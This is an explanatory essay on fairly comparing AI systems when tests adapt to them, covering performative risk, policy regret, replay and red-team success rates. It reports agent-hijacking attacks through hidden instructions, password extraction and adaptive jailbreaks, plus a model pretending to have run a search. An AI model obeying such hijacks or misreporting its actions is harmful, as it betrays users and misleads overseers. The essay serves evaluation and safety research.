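# Comparing AI policies fairly when the test environment adapts to the policy

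## What changes when a test reacts to the system being tested?

People usually test artificial intelligence systems to compare them. A company wants to know whether a new version of its model is safer than the old one, or a buyer wants the better of two products. The simplest method is to give every system the same questions and compare the scores, but much current testing works differently. Red-teamers, the people or programs that attack a system on purpose to find its faults, adjust their attacks to its replies. Benchmark builders remove questions that existing models can already answer. Users, whose everyday work also tests a system, ask for more as they learn what it can do. In all of these settings the system influences the test it faces, so two systems seldom face the same test.

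An oral exam has the same feature. Suppose an examiner chooses each question after hearing the last answer. One student stumbles on integration, and the examiner stays with integration for the rest of the hour. Another student answers the integration question well, and the examiner moves on to harder topics. Each student gets seven questions out of ten right. The examiner may well have learned more about both students than a written exam would have shown, but their scores come from different questions, so it is not obvious what it means to say they did equally well.

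### Basic terms

A *policy* here is an AI system under test together with its settings and safeguards, so the same model behind a different content filter is a different policy. A *situation* is one thing a policy faces in a test or in use, such as a prompt, a conversation, a task or an attack. A *reactive test* is one whose situations depend on the policy under test. Its *response rule* determines which situations each policy meets, and these are the policy's *induced situations*. In an oral exam, the examiner's way of choosing questions is the response rule, and the questions a student gets are the induced situations. Reading one student's questions to another student is a *replay*.

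Machine learning theory has a formal version of the response rule. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, survey research on predictive models that change the very data they try to predict. A traffic service forecasts a clear road, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up. A video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently, and so makes the click more likely. Standard theory scores a model with parameters θ by its average loss on one fixed distribution of data. Performative prediction replaces the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, a function that assigns to each θ the distribution D(θ) that results from deploying that model. The theory also has a measure of how strongly the data react. The map is ε-sensitive if, for any two models θ and θ′,

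W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖,

where W is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least effort it takes to reshape one distribution into the other. With ε = 0 every model meets the same data, and the written exam returns as a special case. The inequality is of little use for comparing the products of two companies, since the distance between two sets of parameters means nothing if the networks have different shapes. The map itself carries over, because it requires only that each policy lead to some distribution of situations.

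This worry is older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority alters the economy it describes. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer. Suppose publishing a forecast ŷ between 0 and 1 causes an outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, then at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true even after publication. So an accurate forecast can exist even when forecasts change the outcome, but anyone comparing AI systems faces a harder question, which this result doesn't answer: which of two forecasters is better when each would have produced a different outcome?

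A reactive test adapts to the policy even if the policy behaves exactly as it always does. This differs from the reverse problem, in which a system detects that it is in a test and behaves differently than it does in use.

### Where tests react

The reaction is easiest to see in automated red-teaming, where the response rule is software that one can read. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system in which one model writes test prompts, the target model answers, and a third model judges the answer. The software counts the tests and failures in each of 12 risk categories. When it uses these counts to choose the next category, it draws a random number for each one from a Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where n is the number of tests so far and f is the number of failures, and picks the category with the highest draw. The average draw is (f + 1)/(n + 2),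 which is 1/3 for a category with no failures in one test, 1/2 for one failure in two tests, and 5/7 for four failures in five tests. Failures therefore make further tests in a category more likely, while categories with few tests keep a fair chance of selection.

In one run of 99 rounds against a strong chat model, the first 12 rounds surveyed the categories and found no failures. At round 13, a probe for cascading hallucination, in which a model trusts an earlier falsehood and builds on it, produced the first non-zero risk score. Of the 87 probes after the survey, 58 targeted the two weakest categories. The same software would have sent a different set of probes to a model with different weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that their failure rates describe what the search found and do not estimate how often a model fails in deployment. *Comparison requires valid measurement*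 (2026) examines whether, and under what conditions, such figures can measure a system's safety.

A benchmark can be adapted to the models it tests before it is published. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace tests such as MMLU, a broad academic benchmark on which leading models had passed 90%. Experts wrote questions across dozens of subjects, and the organisers tried each question on state-of-the-art language models, rejecting those the models could answer before sending the rest to human review. The resulting 2,500 questions are the same for every model, including those released later, but they were selected using the mistakes of the models in the filter. Those models scored low at publication partly because questions they could answer had already been removed.

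When a system is tested with users, no written rule specifies how they will respond to it, so researchers have to infer the rule from usage records. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied requests to Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating software and office work to AI agents. They had a model estimate how long each task would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

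These figures come from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data, and OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) calls the time thresholds directional rather than exact. The same article attributes the shift to Codex's growing capacity for long independent work, which would make it a clear case of users reacting to a policy. But weekly users also multiplied more than fivefold between January and June 2026, so many people in the May sample cannot have been in the December one, and anyone who sends more requests has more chances to cross a threshold. It is therefore hard to say how much of the rise is growing trust. Whatever the cause, the data show that the Codex of May faced different work from the Codex of December, and a comparison between the two has to account for that.

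### What the test reacts to

Some tests depend on what the policy outputs during the test, as when CART chooses a category or the oral examiner chooses a question. These tests are comparatively easy to study because the transcript contains the reasons for each new situation. A researcher can clear the record, run another policy under the same rule and see which situations result. Runs can still differ by chance. The CART software can repeat its own random choices from a stored seed, but the models that write and answer the probes may word things differently on a second run.

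Other tests depend on outputs that someone saw earlier, whether through a filter like the one behind Humanity's Last Exam or through users' habits. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that people do not reset their beliefs about an AI when they move to a new task, and that they delegate based on those beliefs and their own confidence, not on accuracy alone. The answers a policy gave last month can therefore affect how hard its tasks are today. If users think of a new version as the same product, its predecessor's answers matter too. Starting a new session does not remove this effect. The basic distribution map does not capture it either, because the same model always leads to the same distribution, whatever came before. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that researchers have since proposed extensions.

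A test can also depend on facts about the system other than its outputs, such as its maker, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its price or its reputation. A red-teamer who has heard that a certain company's models are weak in some area will look there first, before seeing any output from the target. An attacker who has the weights can prepare attacks on a private copy. CART's probe-writing model uses both a profile of the target and past results.

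A thought experiment separates this last dependence from the other two. Suppose two systems from different companies would give identical outputs in every situation. If the response rule depends only on present or past outputs, the two systems will meet the same situations and earn the same score, apart from chance. If they meet different situations for reasons other than chance, the test is responding to something other than behaviour, and systems that act identically can get different scores. Similarly, decision theorists call a problem fair only if its payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on the algorithm it uses to decide.

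In real use, these kinds of dependence are mixed together. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a March report on how people use Anthropic's Claude models, found that 34% of software developers' tasks on Claude.ai went to Opus, then the company's most capable class of model, compared with 12% of tutors' tasks. Some users may have switched to Opus after noticing better answers, which is a reaction to earlier outputs. Others may choose it by name, or save it for work that justifies its heavier use of their allowance. Usage shares alone can't show how many users had each reason, but in every case Opus gets a different mix of work than the cheaper Claude models do, so its raw success rate is not comparable with theirs.

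### Two simple designs

An evaluator using a reactive test has two obvious options. One is to give all policies the same situations, but this removes the test's reactions to each policy, so a weakness just outside the chosen questions goes undetected. The other is to score each policy on the situations it induces. The policies then have no common set of situations, so a gap between two scores may reflect what the policies met rather than how well they handled it.

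Zhang and colleagues ran both designs on one model, Kimi K2.6. When they sent it a fixed set of stored prompts, between 0% and 5.5% of its answers counted as failures, depending on which of seven models judged them. When they let the search adapt, the rate ranged from 8.1% to 77.0% across 49 pairings of attacking and judging models. The choice of attacker mattered most. Averaged over judges, Kimi failed 12.7% of the time against probes from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 57.8% against probes from GPT-5.5. The exact figures are uncertain because each pairing was run only once, but the gap between attackers is wide enough that a description of the test needs to include the attacker. Kimi's failure rate on the situations it induces is defined only once the rule for how the test responds to it is specified.

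An AI system can look more capable when it is measured on data from its users. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about two hours. In its January report, *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, Anthropic (2026) looked for the same halfway point in tasks that people had brought to Claude, mostly to that same model. It found about 3.5 hours among business customers who reach Claude through its programming interface, and about 19 hours on Claude.ai. Anthropic offers two reasons. Users break a long job into steps and correct the model along the way, and they bring tasks that they already expect to work. Claude also graded its own success, which METR's fixed tasks do not rely on. Both numbers can still be right, because the two-hour figure describes the model on tasks that METR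 picked, while the 19-hour figure describes the model and its users together on tasks that the users picked.

This kind of selection can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A completes 90% of routine tasks and 50% of hard ones, while system B completes 80% and 40%. Users notice that A is better at both, so four in five of the tasks they give A are hard, compared with one in five for B. A then completes 58% of its tasks overall, and B completes 72%.

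Sorting tasks by difficulty before comparing would undo the reversal in this example. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does something similar with tasks that the company's own researchers delegated to coding agents, grouping them by the estimated time a human would need. The researchers delegated longer and higher-level tasks as 2026 went on, yet success rates generally rose in several of these groups between January and July. But the groups are coarse, and people also react to the agent during a task. In more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person stepped in at least once, so two agents working on tasks in the same group may have had quite different amounts of help.

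Replay can combine the designs by presenting one policy with the situations that another induced. Let S(A, B) be the score of policy A on the situations induced by policy B. An evaluator can then set S(A, A) and S(B, B) beside the crossed scores S(A, B) and S(B, A), and has to decide which of these scores to use to compare the policies.

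## Which quantity should two policies be compared on?

Economists faced this problem earlier, when comparing government policies. They estimated from past data how households and firms respond to prices, taxes and incomes, then used the resulting equations to predict the effects of each policy. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such comparisons are invalid however well the equations fit the past, because the equations describe what people chose to do under the old policy, and people change what they do when the policy changes. This argument became known as the Lucas critique.

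One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of output to run high when inflation is high. In his model, sellers see the price in their own market but not the general price level. When their price is higher than they expected, they attribute part of the rise to extra demand and produce more. Output then exceeds its trend by c × (actual inflation − expected inflation), where c is a constant. If c is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation, output is 1% above trend in a year with 4% inflation. After many such years, the trade-off between inflation and output looks dependable. But if a government holds inflation at 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, and output returns to its trend.

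The errors can be large. Lucas considered a tax credit for investment that is absent for five years on average and then present for one. He calculated that it would stimulate investment about 4.5 times as much as an estimate treating the credit as permanent would suggest. A model can forecast well in the short term and still make such errors, because forecasters can keep adjusting its equations as behaviour drifts. Lucas still thought that policies could be compared, but only by estimating how people's behaviour depends on the policy rule, which is the economist's version of a response rule, and only for policy rules that people know and understand.

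### Performative risk

A failure rate measured on one AI system's conversations is open to the same objection. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who founded the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed, built the objection into a definition. Let ℓ(z; θ) be the loss of model θ on a data point z, for instance 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The *performative risk* of a model is its expected loss on the data that its own release brings about:

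PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice, once as the cause of the data and once as the thing that has to deal with them. The *decoupled performative risk* gives these two roles to different models:

DPR(θ, θ′) = E[ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θ).

In DPR(θ, θ′), θ induces the data and θ′ is evaluated on them. S takes its arguments in the opposite order, so S(A, B), the score of A on B's situations, corresponds to DPR(B, A), and S(A, A) corresponds to PR(A).

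A small example from the same paper shows how far apart the two quantities can be. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) retells it as a story about lending. Applicants come in two types, X = +1 and X = −1. The lender's model predicts that an applicant will repay with probability 1/2 + θX, and its loss is the squared error. The actual probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where μ is the underlying difference between the types and ε is how strongly the lender's own model changes behaviour.

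Set μ and ε to 0.2 and compare two models. A calibrated model with θ = 1/4 predicts that 75% of the stronger type will repay, and when the lender uses it, exactly 75% do. A bold model with θ = 1/3 predicts 83%, and 77% repay. Their average squared errors are:

| | On the calibrated model's data | On the bold model's data |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0.188 | 0.179 |
| Bold model | 0.194 | 0.183 |

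The calibrated model has the lower error in both columns, so it does better in every replay. But a lender who releases it will see an error of 0.188, compared with 0.183 for the bold model. The bold model's exaggerated predictions push the two types further apart, which makes repayment easier to predict. This gain outweighs the model's poorer accuracy on any given set of applicants.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects. If φ is the model now in use, then

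PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))],

where Risk(θ, D) is the expected loss of θ on data from D. They call success on the current data *learning*, and they call moving the data to where the loss is smaller *steering*. With the calibrated model in use, the bold one scores 0.194 on current data and gains 0.011 by steering. The gain is real for the lender, but some applicants pay for it. Under the bold model 23% of the weaker type repay, down from 25%.

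The calibrated model is also *performatively stable*, meaning that no other model does better on the data the calibrated model induces. A lender who looks only at those data will therefore find no reason to replace it. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) picture the risk of every model on the data induced by every model as a surface. Performative risk, which is each model's risk on its own data, lies along the diagonal. The lender can check a model's stability with that model's data alone, but needs to know the whole diagonal to find the best model to release.

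### Four scores for two policies

With only two policies, the surface shrinks to a table of four numbers. Suppose that a red-teamer attacks systems A and B separately, and that an evaluator then replays each set of attacks on the other system. The failure rates, invented for illustration, are:

| | On A's situations | On B's situations |
|---|---|---|
| A fails | 40% | 10% |
| B fails | 15% | 30% |

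B looks 25 points better than A on A's situations but 20 points worse on B's. When each system faces its own situations, B is 10 points better. We would expect this pattern from a competent red-teamer, who looks for the faults of the system at hand. Attacks built around one system's faults often miss the other's, so replaying them makes the other system look better than it is.

It is tempting to ask how much of the 10-point gap is due to the policies themselves and how much to the situations they met. One can answer by starting from B on B's situations, replacing B with A, and then replacing the situations:

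S(A, A) − S(B, B) = [S(A, B) − S(B, B)] + [S(A, A) − S(A, B)]
= (10 − 30) + (40 − 10) = −20 + 30.

On this account A is the better policy by 20 points and has the misfortune of meeting situations that are 30 points harder. But one can equally change the situations before the policy:

S(A, A) − S(B, B) = [S(A, A) − S(B, A)] + [S(B, A) − S(B, B)]
= (40 − 15) + (15 − 30) = 25 − 15.

Now A is the worse policy by 25 points, and its situations are 15 points easier.

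Both calculations are correct, and collecting more data would not help an evaluator choose between them, because the four numbers are already exact. The share due to the policy changes sign because the difference between the policies is −20 on B's situations and 25 on A's. The two shares would agree only if A's lead or deficit were the same on both sets. Here they differ by 45 points, which is the interaction S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A). An evaluator could average the shares and report that the policies account for 2.5 points and the situations for 7.5, but A is not 2.5 points worse on either set of situations in the table. When the interaction is large, the evaluator has to specify the situations before the share due to the policy is well defined.

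The right comparison therefore depends on the decision being made. A company choosing which system to release wants to know what will happen after release, so it should compare S(A, A) with S(B, B), provided that the test's response rule resembles the one the system will meet in use. In the example, the company should expect fewer failures from B. A hospital that will send the same scans to whichever system it buys should compare both systems on those scans, which may resemble neither A's situations nor B's. An engineer who wants to know whether a new version handles the attacks that broke the old one should compare the two on the old version's situations.

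S(A, A) answers the release question only for what S measures. In the earlier example, A was better at both routine and hard tasks but had the lower overall success rate, because users gave it mostly hard ones. The overall rates correctly predict the success rate the company would see after each release. But out of 100 tasks each, A completes 40 hard ones and B completes 8, so a company that cares about hard tasks should prefer A. A system can also lower its failure rate by driving difficult users away. If that matters, the score has to count what those users lose.

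The crossed scores sometimes describe real deployments too. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues consider a bank that publishes a simple credit model but privately uses another to make decisions. Applicants adjust to the published model, so the bank's actual risk is the decoupled risk, and the bank can do better by choosing the two models separately than by using any single model. Something similar may happen without deception when a company replaces B with A overnight. For a while, users still make the requests they learned to make with B, so the early results are closer to S(A, B) than to S(A, A).

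### External regret and policy regret

Online learning, the theory of algorithms that act over many rounds and learn as they go, contains the same choice. In round t the learner takes an action X_t and suffers a loss f_t(X_1, …, X_t) between 0 and 1. The loss can depend on earlier actions because the environment may react to them. Researchers call the environment an *adversary*, although it need not be hostile, and call it *adaptive* if it reacts and *oblivious* if it doesn't. A learner's *regret* is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed action y. The usual measure, *external regret*, is

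max over y of E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t) − Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)],

where the sums run over T rounds. It scores y on the history that the learner's own actions produced. *Policy regret* lets y produce its own history:

E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_t)] − min over y of Σ f_t(y, …, y).

In the table above, external regret resembles the 25-point gap, S(A, A) − S(B, A), and policy regret resembles the 10-point gap, S(A, A) − S(B, B). The two definitions are equivalent against an oblivious adversary.

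Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that external regret loses much of its meaning once the adversary adapts. Its benchmark is the loss in an impossible situation, where the adversary reacts to the learner's actions while the learner secretly plays a different action. The measure also rewards bad behaviour. Suppose one action always makes the adversary assign a loss of 1 to every option in the next round. A learner that repeats this action incurs the maximum loss almost every round, but so does every alternative scored on the same history, so the learner's regret stays near a constant. They describe such an algorithm as learning only how to make its competitors look bad. A customer-service system that enraged callers with its first sentence would also score well, because no other system could do better with callers who were already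 enraged.

The other classic illustration is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect.

*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation earns each player 0.6 per round and mutual defection earns 0.2. Two players who use tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, cooperate forever. Yet their external regret keeps growing, because the opponent always cooperates in the recorded history, so always defecting appears to earn more than 0.6 in every round. In a real game, it would earn that much only once, because the opponent would then defect too. If both players minimise external regret, they end up defecting and earning 0.2 per round.

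Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) proved in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that in some environments, every course of play with low external regret has high policy regret, and vice versa. They also found a large class of cases where the two measures don't conflict. If both players use *stable* learning algorithms, whose choices barely change when the opponent's last few moves change, then low external regret implies low policy regret. Several standard algorithms are stable in this sense. Scoring a policy on the history another policy produced is therefore less misleading when the environment reacts slowly.

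### How much the environment remembers

Policy regret is the better measure for a release decision, but a learner cannot always keep it low. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved that for any learner there is an adaptive adversary against which policy regret grows in proportion to T. Some action y has a probability p above zero of being the learner's first action. The adversary assigns no loss in the first round. In every later round it assigns a loss of 1 if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise, whatever the learner does next. The learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while repeating any action other than y from the start would have given a loss of zero. External regret is zero throughout, because all actions have the same loss in any given round.

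The learner fails because it has only one history and cannot go back to the first round. An evaluator in a laboratory often can, by clearing the history before testing the next policy. The result matters more after release, because if a user gives up on a system after one bad answer, the evaluator may never find out what a better first answer would have led to.

The way out is to assume that the adversary forgets. An adversary is *m-memory-bounded* if its loss in each round depends only on the current action and the m before it. The learner can then group the rounds into batches of length τ and repeat one action throughout each batch. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but that action, so the learner sees the losses that the action would bring if it were permanent. If an ordinary algorithm has external regret R(J) over J rounds, its batched version has policy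 regret of at most

τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer batches waste fewer rounds on switching actions, but they leave fewer batches to learn from. In the *bandit* setting, where the learner sees only the loss of the action it took, standard algorithms have R(J) proportional to √J. The first term then grows as √(Tτ), and a batch length τ proportional to T^(1/3) balances it against the second, so that both grow as T^(2/3). The average regret per round therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3). Halving it takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times for external regret at the √T rate. A later lower bound showed that no bandit algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate in general.

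When the test environment keeps a memory, the batches suggest leaving each policy in place for longer than the memory lasts and discarding the results from the adjustment period. Arora, Dekel and Tewari do this in a variant for known m, where the learner ignores the first m losses of each batch.

*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) extends policy regret to *Markov games*, in which the players' actions also move the game from one state to another. Nguyen-Tang and Arora found that bounded memory is no longer enough in this setting. If the opponent's response rule can change arbitrarily between episodes, the amount of experience a learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Fixing the response rule is not enough either, because there may be too many policies to try. With two actions, ten states and ten steps, there are 2^100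 deterministic policies, and the opponent may treat each one differently. Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore add a condition called *consistency*, under which the opponent responds similarly to similar policies, and obtain policy regret of order √T. This does not contradict the T^(2/3) limit for bandits, because the losses in that setting may also change arbitrarily over time.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) reaches the same √T rate for games in which each side sees only part of the state, and proves a matching lower bound. The benchmark is the value of a fixed policy once the opponent has settled into its response to that policy, which is close to what a company wants to know about a release. The result assumes that the opponent's responses vary smoothly with the learner's policy and that observations reveal enough about the hidden state.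 A version of the result covers opponents whose memory fades gradually instead of stopping after m episodes.

Liu and colleagues object that bounded memory can be too strong an assumption for repeated games, since an early move can affect play long after every player has forgotten it. Two tit-for-tat players each remember only one round, yet if one of them defects once by mistake, they take turns defecting from then on. Liu and colleagues propose a measure called *repeated policy regret*, which allows all players to respond to the history and compares the learner with strategies that also respond to it. Without restrictions, this regret also grows in proportion to T in the worst case, so they require players to behave similarly after similar histories. In all these settings, learning what another policy would have caused depends on some limit to how abruptly the environment reacts or how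 long the effects last.

### When replay can stand in for release

An evaluator can also use such a limit to judge when S(A, B), which requires only B's records, is a fair estimate of S(A, A), which requires running A. If the distribution map is ε-sensitive and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance between data points, then scoring θ′ on the data of θ gives an error of at most Lε‖θ − θ′‖. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) therefore treats the decoupled risk as a good proxy when the two models are close. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) also builds on this bound. A developer who releases a model sees the resulting data as well as the score, and can use that data to learn about unreleased models.

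Replay is harder to interpret when situations unfold over several steps, because the record contains the other policy's moves. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) describes estimates taken directly from another agent's records as severely biased. It proposes training a model of the environment and letting the new agent act inside it, which is much like Lucas's advice to estimate the response itself. In conversations, the direction of the error depends on who wrote the earlier turns. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of conversations in which models call software tools, supplies correct earlier turns written by people, and its developers warn that these can serve as examples and inflate a model's later scores. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) notes that a fixed set of answers cannot reveal some behaviour, such as whether a model would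 have asked a clarifying question.

These errors do not necessarily change a ranking. *TurnWise* (2026), a benchmark for conversations of several turns, found that having a weaker model write the earlier replies changed the models' scores but typically not their order. This is reassuring for tests in which every model continues the same conversation, but it does not cover comparisons in which the users or attackers would have said something different to each model.

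The largest measurement of S(new, old) comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with a released model, kept everything up to one of the user's messages, and had the next model write the reply. This is the comparison used in external regret, with a new action inserted into an old history. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. Where the frequency of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming no change from GPT-5.2.

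The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2. To find the source of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations, so they could compare S(new, old) with S(new, new) under the same test software. Most of the large errors came from differences between that software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

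Replay's results were fairly close to those after release, but the conditions favoured it: the models were successive versions of one product, most users were not attackers, and the new model wrote only one reply in each conversation. Even a 2.5-fold gap between replay and release can matter when comparing models, since the rates for nine of the eleven kinds of disallowed content changed by a factor of 2.2 or less between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also uses red-teaming, where the gap between S(new, old) and S(new, new) is likely to be wider because attackers who meet a new model look for its particular faults.

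## When can the results of two red-team exercises be compared?

A model's score on old attacks can differ greatly from its score on attacks developed for it. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an agent will read while working for its user. The agents ran on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded only 11% of the time. Red-teamers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed attacks for this model, practising on some of the test tasks and reserving others for measurement. According to CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

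We cannot tell from the 81% alone whether the new version was less safe than the old one. We would also need to know how the old version would have done against a team that put the same effort into attacking it.

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured adaptation under tighter control. They wrote 21 scenarios in which one model attacks and another defends. In one scenario, the defender is a coding assistant whose context contains an earlier user's password. In each battle, the attacker has up to 15 rounds and sees every earlier reply, while the defender starts afresh each round. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 battles, with 315 against each defender. In the first round, attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded three times against Gemini. By the fifteenth round, they had succeeded in 7.9% of battles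 against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Their conference abstract gives a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, 8.3% to 19.0%.

Extra rounds give an attacker both more attempts and more information. To separate the two effects, Jain and colleagues reran three of the scenarios with 15 attempts per battle and hid the earlier attempts and replies from half of the attackers. The attackers who could see them won 13 of 36 battles, and the others won none. The samples are small, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue more generally in *The Attacker Moves Second* that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against jailbreaks and hijacking.

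Evaluators therefore have good reason to let attackers adapt, provided that the resulting success rates can still be compared.

### What an attack success rate estimates

An *attack success rate* is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved against a system under stated conditions. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft compare this rate to the result of a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors use these figures to estimate the probability that a future patient from the wider population would survive three years on each treatment. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an *estimand*. Red-team exercises have estimands too, but published studies often leave them unclear.

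Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand with a *probabilistic threat model*, which has three parts. The success criterion s gives 1 to a response that really is the unwanted behaviour and 0 to any other. The goal distribution D describes how likely each harmful request is. The conditions C cover the rest of the attack, including the attacker's information, resources and constraints. In the simplest case the attacker sends each request once, unaltered. If L(P) is the response of system L to request P, the estimand is

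α = Pr[s(L(P); P) = 1], with P drawn from D.

In practice, a list of requests represents D, and a judge, often another AI model, does its best to apply s.

A change to any part of the threat model, including the attacker's goals, can change which system looks safer. Jain and colleagues repeated some scenarios with 60 battles per defender. In one, Opus gave away the password in 30 battles and Gemini in 3. In another, where the defender recommends papers for a conference and the attacker forges reviewers' scores, Opus never gave in and Gemini did 26 times. If an attacker's goals were a mixture of these two, Opus would have the higher failure rate when passwords made up more than about 49% of the mixture, and Gemini would below that share. Which model is safer therefore depends on how common each goal is judged to be, or how much harm it does. CAISI makes a related point about an average success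 rate of 57% over five hijacking tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to deleting a user's files and demanding a ransom.

The success criterion matters as much. Jain and colleagues normally check particular parts of the defender's output, and by this rule attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against Opus and 9.5% against GPT-5.4. They also tried a broader rule that searches the whole output for protected information. The rates then rose to 15.2% for Opus and 10.8% for GPT-5.4, so Opus went from slightly better to worse. The broader rule catches some real disclosures that the usual one misses, but it also counts replies in which the defender merely repeats something the attacker supplied. More battles would not settle which rule is better, because the rules differ in what they count as a failure.

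The conditions include which system an attack was developed on. Researchers call an attack *direct* if they develop it on the target and *transferred* if they develop it on another system. Direct attacks on A yield S(A, A), and attacks transferred from B to A yield S(A, B). A study that compares a direct rate for one system with a transferred rate for another is therefore comparing different estimands.

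Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together are enough to make success rates comparable. *Conceptual coherence* requires that comparing the estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, would support the claim someone wants to make. *Measurement validity* requires that each measured rate be an accurate estimate of its estimand. Neither condition requires identical tests. A study of toxic speech in Canada, for instance, needs the same definition of toxicity in English and French but different ways of detecting it. An identical test can also be invalid, as when a developer trains a new version of a model on a benchmark's questions and then compares its score with the old version's.

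In adaptive red-teaming, the rates for two systems can be compared even if the attacks they face (the induced situations) are entirely different. The threat model must specify how the attacker searches for attacks (the response rule), and that search must be the same for both systems.

### One attempt and many

Conceptual coherence often fails simply because the attacks being compared get different numbers of attempts. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues tested two attack methods on Meta's Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 31% method was judged on one final response to each request. The 89% method generated 392 responses to each request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge.

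Suppose a single response to some request has a 1% chance of success. The probability that at least one of 392 responses succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 ≈ 0.98.

So a request that nearly always fails under one way of counting nearly always succeeds under the other. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing the two counts to comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. A fairer comparison would have used the best of 392 attempts for both methods.

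Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how much repetition achieves by itself. Junjie Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attack methods, which had around 50 attempts at each goal, with a baseline of asking once. On a small Llama 2 model, the baseline succeeded for 31% of requests and the best method for 88%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times, they got at least one success for 83% of requests. The 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable because the two studies used different settings and judges. Still, it seems likely that much of the best method's apparent advantage came from having more attempts.

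Comparisons between systems can go wrong in the same way, because "success rate" can mean successes per goal or successes per attempt. The security firm Gray Swan hosted a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. Gray Swan calculates its success rates per attempt, and there were more than 272,000 attempts. If attackers achieved every goal but needed 50 attempts for each, the success rate would be 2% per attempt and 100% per goal.

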